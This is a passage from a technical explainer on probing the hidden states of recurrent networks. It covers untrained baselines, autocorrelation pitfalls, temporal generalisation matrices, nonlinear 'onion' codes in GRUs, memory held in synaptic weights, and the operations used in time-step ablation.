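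The method is still in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both describe how to implement it. It can also be applied to linear probes on recurrent states, provided each block consists of whole sequences, as the held-out data do.

### Why an untrained network passes

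A recurrent network with random weights also carries its inputs forward, so a high probe score doesn't show that training put the variable in the state. If such a network is linear, we can calculate exactly how much a linear probe recovers.

Let the network have $N$ units and a single number $x_t$ as input at each step, with recurrent weights $W$ and input weights $v$:

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + v\,x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

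Substituting the formula into itself until it reaches the start gives

$$h_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} W^k v \; x_{t-k}.$$

So the state is a sum in which every input has its own vector: $v$ for the newest, $Wv$ for the one before it, $W^2 v$ for the one before that. Suppose the sequence has at most $N$ steps and these vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then for each $k$ there are probe weights $a_k$ with $a_k \cdot W^k v = 1$ and $a_k \cdot W^j v = 0$ for every other $j$. Applying them to the state leaves one term of the sum:

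$$a_k \cdot h_t = x_{t-k}.$$

A linear probe can therefore recover every input of the sequence exactly, and the derivation does not assume that the network has been trained. *Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2023) cites proofs that random weights meet the independence condition with probability one.

We can check this with the two-unit memory network from the first section, where $v = (1, 0)$ and $Rv = (0, 1)$. If the network receives two arbitrary inputs, $x_1$ and then $x_2$, instead of a cue and a blank, its final state is $(x_2, x_1)$, and a linear probe can read both. A third input, $x_3$, changes the state to $(x_3 - x_1,\; x_2)$. A probe can still read $x_2$ exactly, but $x_1$ and $x_3$ now share a coordinate. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the best linear probe has an $R^2$ of 1 for $x_2$ and 0.5 for each of $x_1$ and $x_3$. The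 three values add up to 2, the number of units.

For independent inputs of equal variance, the $R^2$ values of linear probes for all past inputs add up to at most $N$, the number of units in the network. Herbert Jäger introduced this total in 2002 as the memory capacity of echo state networks. *The echo state approach to analyzing and training recurrent neural networks* describes his method, which leaves a large random network unchanged and trains only the connections from it to the output. An output trained to recall an earlier input is therefore a linear probe on an untrained network. Jäger reported that recall over 100 steps was easy to obtain.

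Any weighted sum of the inputs is also readable in this way, and that covers some variables that sound like achievements. Nesting depth is one. If an opening bracket enters as +1 and a closing bracket as −1, the depth is the sum of the inputs so far, so a linear probe can read it exactly from a random linear network as long as the string has no more symbols than the network has units. Running parity is different. With inputs of ±1 it corresponds to a product, and for fair random inputs a linear regression on a linear network's state does no better than guessing the average once there are two or more of them. A high probe score for parity is thus much better evidence of learned computation than an equally high score for depth. (A random network with tanh units does form some products of its inputs, so parity needs an untrained baseline too.)

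In practice, a probe recovers less from an untrained network than the theorem implies. If each step shrinks the old state by a factor of 0.9, an input from 100 steps ago shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a small penalty on the probe's weights keeps the probe from recovering it. Ballarin and colleagues found that numerical problems of this kind had led many studies to over- or underestimate memory capacity, and some to recommend network designs based on these errors. Experimenters therefore have to measure the untrained baseline, using the same architecture and probe.

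### Measured untrained baselines

Zhang and Bowman did this for language, probing for parts of speech and for supertags, a finer set of 1,327 labels that record how a word combines with its neighbours. They also repeated everything with 1% of the probe's training data. The untrained column shows scores for the first recurrent layer of one randomly initialised LSTM; a second such LSTM scored within about a point of it.

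| Task and probe data | Word's most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all data | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| Supertags, all data | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% of data | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 1% of data | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the random network's gain over the word-only baseline is 54% of the best trained network's gain for parts of speech and 64% for supertags. With 1% of the data, the random network falls below that baseline, while the trained network's performance on parts of speech barely drops.

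Their explanation was that the random states preserve neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples memorises which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from the state. The untrained networks beat every trained one. Training had therefore made neighbouring words harder to recover from the states but grammatical tags easier, which is hard to explain if the trained networks' tag scores came only from remembering neighbours. Code length shows the difference between trained and random networks without reducing the probe's training data. For parts of speech on ELMo's first recurrent layer, Voita and Titov measured 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random ones, although the accuracies were only two points apart.

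A similar result comes from a task outside language. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained GRUs with 50 units to predict reward in a simulated version of an experiment on mice. A reward follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, but in one version of the task 10% of the rewards never arrive. An ideal observer would keep a belief, meaning a probability for each of the task's 25 possible states, and update it at every step. The networks were not trained to produce beliefs, but a linear regression recovered the beliefs from held-out network states with an average $R^2$ of 0.61 in one version of the task and 0.67 in the other.

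Before training, the same networks gave 0.38 and 0.41. These figures may understate how well untrained networks can score, because they come from the software's default starting weights, under which the response to an input dies away quickly. When Hennig and colleagues used larger starting weights, arranged so that responses lasted longer, they could read beliefs well from networks whose recurrent weights they never trained. An experimenter who tries only one scale of random weights may therefore get too low a baseline.

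The trained networks differed from the random ones in how their state changed over time. In this task a belief should take longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, and the state of every trained network did. The random networks with the larger starting weights took about 200 steps to settle after either event, whereas the belief needs about 15 after an odour. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* later discussed the finding about untrained networks and added a limit to it. On a task that requires a discrete choice between acting and waiting, networks came close to the best possible performance only when their recurrent connections were trained. A belief that a probe can read from a random network may therefore still be too rough to solve the task.

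### Information and accessibility

There is a more general objection behind the success of random networks. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that a network's representation is a deterministic function of its input, and that processing can't add information. For a recurrent network,

$$I(h_t;\, y) \;\le\; I(x_1, \dots, x_t;\, y),$$

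where $I$ is the mutual information and $y$ the variable. The state never holds more information about parity than the string of bits does. If no two strings lead to the same state, it holds exactly as much, and that can be true of a random network as well as a trained one. On this view, asking how much information the state has about $y$ is a roundabout way of asking about the input, and an experimenter who does want to estimate it should use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

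The inequality is a theorem, so a defence of probing has to be that probes measure something else. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give that something a definition. Fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, for example all linear probes. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to y) = H_{\mathcal V}(y) - H_{\mathcal V}(y \mid h),$$

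where $H_{\mathcal V}(y)$ is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in the family can reach without seeing $h$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(y \mid h)$ the lowest it can reach with it. If the family contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear probes, processing can increase it.

The product of two random bits, each ±1, is again an example. The pair has 1 bit of mutual information with the product but no linearly usable information about it, because the best linear probe assigns each value of the product a probability of one half for every input. If a network multiplies the bits and stores the result in one coordinate of its state, a linear probe on that state recovers the full bit.

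This reply seems right, but it narrows what a high score can show. The claim is now that the network made the variable easier to read linearly, and the natural comparison is with a linear probe of the same kind on the whole input so far, not just the current symbol. Parity can pass that test. Depth can't, because a linear probe on the raw brackets already reads it perfectly, and the most that the network can have done is to avoid forgetting. (Compressing a long string of brackets into a few numbers that still give the depth may be an achievement too, but to show it one has to compare the number of coordinates and not the accuracy.)

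### Slow drift

In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of the neurons in a set of mouse recordings correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. He meant it as satire, according to The Transmitter. Firing rates and prices both drift slowly, and two slow series will often rise and fall together a few times by chance. The relation then looks strong in statistical tests that treat every time point as an independent observation.

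Recurrent states drift as well. Suppose each of two unrelated series moves a little at every step, and the correlation between neighbouring values is $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. If this correlation dies away geometrically with distance, then $n$ steps are worth only about

$$n \, \frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab}$$

independent observations when we judge the correlation between the two. With $a = b = 0.99$, which is what a GRU coordinate with its update gate at 0.01 can produce, 10,000 steps are worth about 100. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, describe the same loss in brain imaging. A probe makes matters worse, since it searches through all the weighted sums of the coordinates for one that happens to drift along with the label.

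Splitting the data by sequence guards against much of this when there are many separate sequences, but not when the experiment is one long run, such as an agent in a continuing environment or a model processing a book. Suppose the run has 10,000 steps and the label is a coin toss redrawn every 500 steps. If the experimenter fits the probe on the first 8,000 steps and tests it on the last 2,000, the test contains only four coin tosses. If the state also changes so slowly that the probe's guess stays the same within each stretch of 500 steps, a probe with no information about the label will score 75% or more nearly a third of the time.

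The standard safeguard is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and measure its chance score. The shuffled labels have to vary as slowly as the real ones. Shuffling step by step makes the slowly varying label here change quickly, so the chance scores will cluster within a point or so of 50%, and an accidental 75% will look like overwhelming evidence.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several remedies on simulated drifting signals, some of which were related and some not. The best was the pseudosession method, which works when the experimenter used a random rule to generate one of the signals. For a probe, the experimenter runs the rule again to get, say, 99 new label sequences that the network never received, fits a probe to each, and compares their scores with the real one. The real score would beat all 99 by chance only 1 time in 100. This method is easy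 to use with artificial networks because the experimenter usually wrote the program that generates the task.

When the labels come from existing data, such as the topics of real articles, one cannot generate new labels by rerunning a rule. If there are many sequences of equal length, one can instead pair the states of each sequence with the labels of another. This leaves both time courses intact. It also preserves whatever all the sequences share at a given step, so if position alone predicts the label, the probe will also score well on the mismatched pairs.

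### Variables that travel together

Position in the sequence is the most common stand-in for another variable in a recurrent network, because nearly any state that changes over time indicates roughly how many steps have passed. In a string of brackets, the depth is odd exactly when the number of symbols so far is odd, so a probe for odd depth may be detecting only whether the step count is odd. If every sequence has 50 steps, the number remaining is always 50 minus the number elapsed, so a probe can't show which of the two the network tracks. To separate them, the experimenter has to vary the sequence length and make sure the network can work out the length from its input.

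In language, the stand-in is often the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes on ELMo's first recurrent layer were more accurate at parts of speech than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that the first layer, being closer to the input, makes individual words easier to identify, and that probes on that layer use this information. Its higher accuracy may therefore not mean that it represents parts of speech better. The errors of their large nonlinear probe suggest a similar shortcut. It often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plurals, presumably by combining one cue for proper nouns with another for plural endings.

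An experimenter who suspects that the probe relies on a particular stand-in $z$ for the variable can fit one probe to $z$ alone and another to $z$ and the state together, then compare their log losses on held-out sequences. The difference measures how much the state improves the prediction once $z$ is known. A small difference could mean that the state holds only $z$, or that $z$ predicts the variable so well that the state can add little.

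Sequences in which the two variables differ are more informative. Suppose the variable $y$ and the stand-in $z$ are both ±1 and agree in 90% of sequences, and the state stores only $z$. A probe for $y$ will score 90% overall and 0% on the sequences where they disagree. This test requires keeping the original probe, because $y$ is always $-z$ in those sequences, and a new probe fitted to them alone would flip its sign and score 100%.

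An even better method is to generate sequences in which $y$ and $z$ are unrelated, and to fit and test the probe on those. A probe on a state that stores only $z$ then scores 50%. However, the training data may not have included such sequences. If $y$ and $z$ always agreed in training, the network had no incentive to represent them separately, and its states on the new sequences may depend on arbitrary details of its initial weights.

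## What a low probe score shows

A probe can fail to read a variable from a state that holds it. Suppose a network reads a cue, receives only empty inputs for fifty steps and still answers correctly. Its full state must have carried the cue through all fifty steps, so a probe that scores at chance at step 20 has missed it. The network may encode the cue differently at step 20 than at the steps used to fit the probe, the code may not be linear, or the cue may be in a part of the full state that the experimenter left out of the probe's input.

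### A code that changes at every step

The two-unit memory network from the first section turns its state by 90 degrees at each step. A probe for the cue $c$ fitted at step 1, where the state is $(c, 0)$, puts all its weight on the first coordinate. At step 2 the state is $(0, c)$, so the probe's output is zero for both cues and its accuracy falls to chance. At step 3 the state is $(-c, 0)$ and every prediction is wrong. Over the five steps its accuracy is 100, 50, 0, 50 and 100%. A probe fitted separately at each step is right every time, so the first probe's drop to 50% at step 2 does not mean that the network has lost the cue.

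Pooling the steps makes the problem worse. Over steps 1 to 4, a cue of +1 takes the state through $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, and a cue of −1 takes it through the same points in a different order. Each point therefore has each label half the time, so a probe trained on the pooled data scores 50%. Any other classifier that receives the state without the step number also scores 50%, however complex it is. The state has 1 bit of mutual information with the cue at each step, but none in the pooled data.

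Adding step 5, which repeats step 1, raises the best pooled score to 60%, though the network is unchanged. Over steps 1 to 4, giving the pooled probe the step number as an extra coordinate raises its best score to 75%. It can't do better because weights that are right at step 1 are wrong at step 3, and the step number can only shift the probe's output up or down.

### The temporal generalisation matrix

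To find changes of this kind, an experimenter can fit a probe at each step and test it at every step. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, set out this method for recordings of brain activity and called the resulting table a temporal generalisation matrix. Each row belongs to the step at which the experimenter fitted the probe, and each column to the step of the test. For the two-unit network, the accuracies in per cent are:

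| Fitted at | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Step 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Step 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Step 5 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The diagonal holds the ordinary per-step scores. A network that kept the cue in one fixed coordinate would have the same diagonal, but its matrix would be 100 everywhere. If the information passed through a chain of different codes, only the diagonal and nearby cells would have high scores. If an early code came back later, a separate patch of high scores would appear off the diagonal. King and Dehaene simulated these cases and pointed out that they can't be told apart from the diagonal alone.

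Both extremes occur in brain recordings. In one experiment they describe, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that was the same or different. Classifiers could tell the two cases apart from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the sound, but each classifier worked only near the time point it was fitted on. A later brain response, to rare melodies among frequent ones, gave a square block of high scores, which indicates a stable code.

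Accuracy can be misleading in such a table. Suppose the state is a single number, $c$ at step 1 and $c + 5$ at step 2. A probe fitted at step 1 with its threshold at zero will label every sequence +1 at step 2 and be 50% accurate. It still scores every sequence with a cue of +1 above every sequence with a cue of −1, so the direction of the code is the same and only the constant has changed. King and Dehaene prefer the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random example of one class gets a higher score than a random example of the other. In this example, it is 1 at both steps.

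A probe can also score low off the diagonal when the memory has not changed. Suppose the first coordinate holds the cue at every step and the second holds the current input. At step 1 the current input is the cue, so the state is $(c, c)$, and a penalised probe divides its weight equally between the coordinates. At step 2 the second coordinate is a new random symbol $r$, either +1 or −1. The probe's output is now proportional to $c + r$, which is zero half the time, so its accuracy falls to 75%. A probe fitted at step 2 gives the second coordinate no weight and is 100% accurate at both steps. The transfer fails in only one direction, so an experimenter has to compare the entries on both sides of the diagonal before saying that the network changed its code.

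### Singular and plural in an LSTM

In English, a present-tense verb must agree with its subject in number, as in "the dog chases" and "the dogs chase". Other nouns may come between the two, and one that differs in number from the subject is called an attractor, because it can lead a speaker or a model to use the wrong verb form. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used probes to study how an existing language model, an LSTM with two layers and 650 hidden units, kept track of the subject's number across intervening nouns. The model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 78.1% of the ordinary test sentences and in 70.7% of "nonce" sentences, which have the same grammar but randomly substituted words.

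They first fitted pooled probes to the states at all the words of 1,000 sentences, labelling every state with the number of the main verb. There was one probe for each part of the LSTM: the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates, in both layers. They then tested these probes separately on sentences that the model got right and sentences that it got wrong. The mean accuracies over time steps for the hidden states and memory cells were:

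| Part of the network | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Lower memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Upper hidden state | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Upper memory cell | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The probe's scores were highest at or just after the subject and the verb, and lower in between. Because the model usually chose the right verb, Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that it was keeping the subject's number in some form, not losing it after the subject. They suspected that the model encoded the number differently in the middle of the sentence, and fitted a probe at each time step to check.

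The resulting matrix covers the memory cell of the upper layer, with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. For sentences that the model got right, accuracy was high along the whole diagonal. Probes fitted at steps 1 to 5 also worked well at one another's steps, while those fitted at the subject or the verb did poorly at other steps. The probe fitted at step 4 was the most accurate across all the steps. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the model has at least two codes for number, a short-term "surface" code around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" code over the words that follow.

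The lasting code is better supported than the short-term memory code. At the subject and at the verb, the word the model has just read itself carries the number, so a probe fitted there can use traces of that word, as the probe fitted to $(c, c)$ did. Such a probe would then fail at later steps because the current word had changed. A separate short-term memory code would explain why those probes transfer poorly, but so would a single lasting code plus a trace of the current word.

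### Scores below chance

For sentences that the model got wrong, the probes scored below chance at steps 4 and 5, just after the attractor. The scores would have been around 50% if the states no longer contained any information about number, which is how Giulianelli and colleagues interpreted the result. In the two-unit network, the probe from step 1 scores 0% at step 3, and reversing its predictions recovers every cue. A two-way probe that is right 30% of the time becomes right 70% of the time when reversed. If the two labels are equally common, either version supplies at least 0.12 bits about the label.

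An attractor has the opposite number to the subject by definition, so when a probe for the subject's number is reliably wrong after the attractor, its output reliably matches the attractor's number. This suggests that the attractor's number had replaced the subject's in the model's memory. A model that had lost the number would have no stored number on which to base the verb form, whereas one that had stored the attractor's number would give the wrong form a fairly high probability. King and Dehaene interpreted below-chance scores similarly. When a probe for an image's position was wrong at the moment the image disappeared, they took this to mean that the pattern had returned "with a reversed polarity".

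How far the scores fall below chance also matters. In their first experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues used test sets of about 50 to 100 sentences, for which the standard error of a chance score is 5 to 7 percentage points. A score of 45% is therefore compatible with no information, but 25% is not. The reversed reading is also of limited use because it applies to sentences in which the model chose the wrong verb, and an observer can't tell whether to reverse the probe without knowing whether the model is about to make an error.

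For these sentences, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. Part of the problem therefore seemed to be how the model initially stored the number, which gave Giulianelli and colleagues a place to intervene.

### Correcting the state after the subject

They fitted probes to the hidden state and memory cell of each layer. Then they let the model read a sentence as far as its subject, stopped it, and changed these four vectors so that each probe moved a little towards the correct number. After that the model read the rest of the sentence as usual. For a logistic probe that gives probability $p$ to "plural", with $y = 1$ if plural is correct and 0 if singular is, the change is

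$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w,$$

where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $\eta$ the step size, which they set to 0.5. If the probe is already right and confident, $y - p$ is near zero and the state barely moves. If the right answer is plural and the probe gives it a probability of only 0.2, the state moves by $0.4\,w$.

After the correction, the model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonce sentences. Its predictions of other words hardly changed. Probes at later steps remained more accurate, and in some places the gain grew as the sentence went on. The gates changed too, although the experimenters had not altered them directly.

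On ordinary sentences, the rise from 78.1% to 85.4% is a net gain of only three sentences out of 41. The net gain of 18 on the 369 nonce sentences is firmer evidence. Because the correction uses the right answer, it is a test of what the state does and not a way to improve a model on new text. If the probes had found a pattern that the model does not use, moving the state along $w$ should not have improved its verbs. A push of the same size in a random direction would be a useful comparison, since it would show how often any disturbance at the subject changes the verb.

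### Other networks whose codes move

The two-unit network was built by hand, but rotation also appears in the best solution to a memory task. *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025), a student project at Imperial College London, studied linear recurrent networks that have to repeat their input after a fixed delay. For two units, the best arrangement of past inputs in the state was an inward spiral. Each input's vector rotates and shrinks slightly at every step, so newer and older inputs point in different directions. A probe fitted to an input as it arrives would lose it later, as in the hand-built network, even though the network is keeping the input in order to repeat it.

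A moving code also makes a network sensitive to timing, because the network's readout has fixed weights. If the two-unit network had to answer after step 4 instead of step 5, it would be right only by chance, and after step 3 it would always be wrong. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) note in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* that plain recurrent networks are known for this problem, and that a network that has learned to answer at one step may fail if it has to wait for one more empty input. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 units to report three facts about earlier inputs after a delay of up to five empty steps.

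Hintze and colleagues measured, without fitting probes, how much of the information passing from input to output each unit carried, and repeated the measurement at each step after the input had ended. This can show information moving from one set of units to another. They report that under less favourable conditions the information was "moving around" within the network. Only the recurrent weights could have moved it, because the inputs were empty by then.

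When a network holds several items at once, its representation of them can change shape as well as direction. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) examines networks that store several stimuli and retrieve them in sequence, and considers two ways a fixed readout could retrieve the right stimulus at the right time. The network could turn the part of its state that represents the relevant stimulus towards the readout while keeping the overall shape the same. Or it could change the shape by compressing the part that represents the stimulus not currently needed. The networks' memory had the shape of a torus, and the paper describes its geometry as dynamic.

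If the network rotates its state, a probe fitted at an earlier step fails, but a new one fitted at the later step does as well as before. If the network compresses its representation of one stimulus, even a new probe may fail because of its penalty on large weights, so the experimenter should refit with a smaller penalty before concluding that the network has lost information about the stimulus.

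### Storage by magnitude

A code can also stay put and still be out of reach of a linear probe. Suppose that a network stores two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each +1 or −1, in a single number:

$$h = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3} x_2.$$

The four possible values of $h$ are −4/3, −2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. The sign of $h$ gives the first symbol, so a linear probe reads it perfectly. The second symbol is −, +, − and + for these values in order. A linear probe on one number has only one threshold, so it gets at most three of the four cases right. If we store a third symbol at a scale of 1/9, a linear probe for it reaches only 62.5% accuracy. All three symbols are still easy to recover in order. The sign of $h$ gives the first, and after each symbol's contribution is subtracted, the sign of the remainder gives the next.

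In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found that small GRUs learn something very like this. They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. While repeating, the network receives each of its outputs as the next input. GRUs of every size learned the task, repeating 95% to 100% of sequences without error.

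They first tested the natural hypothesis that the state after the last symbol has a separate linear subspace for each position, so that one set of directions holds only the third symbol, for example. They learned a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions. They then copied the coordinates assigned to some positions from the state of one sequence into the state of another and let the GRU continue. If the hypothesis is right, the GRU should repeat the second sequence with only the symbols at those positions replaced by those from the first.

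This failed completely for the small networks, and so did a version in which each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring symbols. Csordás and colleagues then looked at the update gates. In a GRU with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together as the input went on, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. They call the result an onion representation, in which a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs and its size in the state gives its position. No separate subspace can hold the third position, because every direction that picks up the third symbol also picks up the others, each at its own scale.

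When the GRU starts to repeat, the largest layer decides the first output. That output returns as input, which allows the network to remove its layer from the state, and the next symbol becomes the largest. To test this account, Csordás and colleagues replaced the symbol at position $j$ by changing the state to

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

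Here $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ are learned vectors for the two symbols, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $s_j$ is the scale for position $j$. They learned the scale's four parameters separately for each coordinate while the GRU's weights stayed fixed. The accuracies of the three kinds of intervention, in per cent, were:

| Intervention | 64 units | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
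|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Change by magnitude | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1 meant the scale could change with position only at one preset rate, and accuracy fell to 21%.

Larger networks behaved differently. In a GRU with 1,024 units, individual gates closed sharply at different steps, freezing some coordinates after the first symbol, others after the second, and so on. This gives each position its own subspace, which a linear method can find. Yet the magnitude intervention works on these networks too, at 94%. Csordás and colleagues suggest that gates closing one after another are similar enough to a gradual fading for the intervention to imitate. Its success therefore does not by itself show that a network stores symbols by magnitude. The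 evidence that the small networks do so also depends on the failure of the linear methods. Csordás and colleagues checked that this was not just a weakness of those methods on small states, and the same method did find separate subspaces in small networks that repeated the sequence without receiving their own outputs.

The onion code suits a network that recalls a list in order or in reverse, but it does not let the network access an arbitrary item at any time. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small GRUs and did not look for it in LSTMs, state-space models or Transformers. It is still a clear counterexample to the assumption that any information a network uses must be linearly readable.

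### Memory outside the probed vector

Probing only part of a network's state can make a continuous memory look intermittent. In the two-unit network, the full state carries the cue at every step. If an experimenter could record only the first unit, though, the cue would seem to vanish at step 2, return reversed at step 3, vanish again at step 4 and come back at step 5.

A probe on an LSTM's hidden state can score low even when the memory cell holds the variable, because a nearly closed output gate keeps most of the cell's contents out of the hidden state. In the language model that Giulianelli and colleagues studied, probes on the upper hidden state and the upper cell scored almost the same, 0.90 and 0.91. The scores could differ more in another LSTM, and probing both vectors takes little extra work.

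In a Mamba layer the risk is larger, because the rest of the layer receives only $y_t = C_t h_t$, and $C_t$ depends on the current input. Suppose one channel has the state $(a, b)$, and $C_t$ is $(1, 0)$ at ordinary words, so the output is $a$, and $(0, 1)$ at a question, so the output is $b$. A probe on this output would not detect $b$ until the question arrives, unless $a$ happened to be related to $b$, and a researcher might conclude that the layer stored $b$ at that step. A probe on the recurrent state, like the one Yarden and colleagues used on Mamba-2, would detect $b$ from the moment the layer stored it.

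The most thorough demonstration comes from networks modelled on brain circuits. Connections between neurons change in strength for a short time after use, so recent activity leaves a trace in the connections even when the neurons have gone quiet. In the 2018 preprint of *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, Masse, Yang and colleagues asked whether networks with such connections would use them as a memory. The figures below are from that preprint; the journal version appeared in 2019. Their networks had 100 recurrent units, half with connections that strengthened with use and half with connections that weakened. These effects could last for seconds, so the full state of a network included its connection strengths as well as its unit activity.

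Twenty networks were trained to view a pattern moving in one of eight directions for half a second, wait for one second, view a second pattern, and say whether the directions matched. Training also penalised high activity. Every 10 milliseconds, two linear classifiers were fitted to identify the first direction, one from the activity of the 100 units and the other from the 100 connection strengths. The connection-strength classifier was 100% accurate throughout the delay in all 20 networks. By the end of the delay, the activity classifier was below 40% accuracy in every network, and in 15 of them it was not significantly better than the chance level of one in eight. An experimenter who saw only the activity would have concluded that most of these networks had forgotten the direction, yet every network was right on more than 97% of trials.

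Masse and colleagues then tested which of the two stores the networks relied on. When the second pattern appeared, they exchanged activity between trials, so that each trial continued with its own connection strengths but another trial's activity. In a separate test, they exchanged the connection strengths and left the activity alone. In 14 of the 15 networks where decoding from activity was at chance, exchanging activity had no significant effect, and exchanging connection strengths reduced accuracy to a level not significantly above chance. Setting all activity to zero for the last tenth of a second of the delay also did little harm.

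Across the 20 networks, those with higher probe scores tended to have lower accuracy after their activity was exchanged (a correlation of −0.82). The probe's low score was therefore informative about the vector it read, but it would have been a mistake to extend that result to the rest of the state.

When the task was changed to judging whether the second direction was 90 degrees clockwise from the first, all 20 networks relied on both stores, and exchanging either one hurt their performance. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, or with connection effects that faded sooner, no network solved the original task by silent storage. Later networks showed a similar pattern. In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) trained networks with and without connections whose strengths changed in this way to remember objects. Both kinds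 kept their memories through distractions in the middle of the delay. According to MIT News, the activity of the networks with changing connections became harder to decode during the delay, while a decoder on their connection strengths still found the remembered item.

### What a stronger probe fixes, and what it costs

When a linear probe scores low, a neural network probe can help if the state holds the variable in a form that a small network can compute, such as the product of two coordinates. It does not help with the pooled data from the two-unit network, because both cues occupy the same four points. Using a separate linear probe for each time step solves that problem. A stronger probe also cannot find a variable that is absent from the vector it receives. In the networks with changing connections, the solution was to give the same kind of linear classifier a different part of the full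 state.

A probe needs a suitable structure, as well as general expressive power, to decode the onion code. Csordás and colleagues fitted several probes to the final states of their 64-unit GRUs. A linear probe and a multilayer neural network, which both had to predict the whole sequence at once, failed. A GRU probe that produced the symbols one by one failed when it did not receive its own outputs and succeeded when it did. A probe designed to subtract each layer in turn also succeeded, recovering the sequence with 98% accuracy.

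Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that a decoder without this feedback can't possibly read an onion code is too strong if taken literally. The GRU that succeeds starts from the final state and then uses only its own outputs, so all nine outputs are a function of that state. A feedforward network with enough layers could compute the same function by copying the nine steps. The experiment shows that the probes without feedback did not learn to do so from the training they received. In practice, then, even a fairly powerful probe can score badly on a state that determines the whole answer.

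A strong probe's success is harder to interpret. The control tasks in the previous section showed that a large probe can memorise almost any labels given to words. It can also perform a computation that the network did not. If a state stores only the last five bits, a strong enough probe can compute their parity, so a high score would not show whether the network had computed it. Success with the GRU probe that receives its own outputs is even weaker evidence about how the network stores the sequence. That probe has the same form as the original network, and the network's correct answers had already shown that the sequence was in the state. Csordás and colleagues learned more from the designed probe because it was built to read a particular code and could have failed if the code were different.

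Before taking a low score as evidence that the state lacks a variable, an experimenter can fit the same probe, with the same number of sequences and the same penalty, to a variable the state is known to hold. For example, if the inputs after the cue are empty and the network still answers correctly, its state must have carried the information about the cue that the answer requires. If the probe misses this known variable too, its low score on the variable of interest is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

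## Removing a time step and what each operation takes away

Unlike a probe, a time-step ablation changes the network's computation at chosen steps. The term covers several operations that remove different things. Blanking the tenth word of a sentence, deleting it, and resetting the state just after it can each give a different result in the same network.

### Five changes to the update

The intact network computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. Let $m$ be a filler input and $r$ a replacement state.

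| Operation | Change | What it removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input masking at step $t$ | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, m)$ | The input $x_t$ | The earlier state, the later inputs and the number of updates |
| Deleting step $t$ | $h_t = h_{t-1}$ | $x_t$ and one update | The earlier state and the later inputs, which arrive one update sooner |
| State replacement at step $t$ | $h_t = r$ | Everything the state held from steps 1 to $t$ | The later inputs |
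| Cutting step $s$ off from step $t$ | $M_{t,s} = 0$ (defined below) | The direct contribution of $x_s$ to the output at step $t$ | $x_s$ in the state and in all other outputs |
| Masking a segment | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, m)$ at every step of the segment | All inputs in the segment | The inputs outside it and the number of updates |

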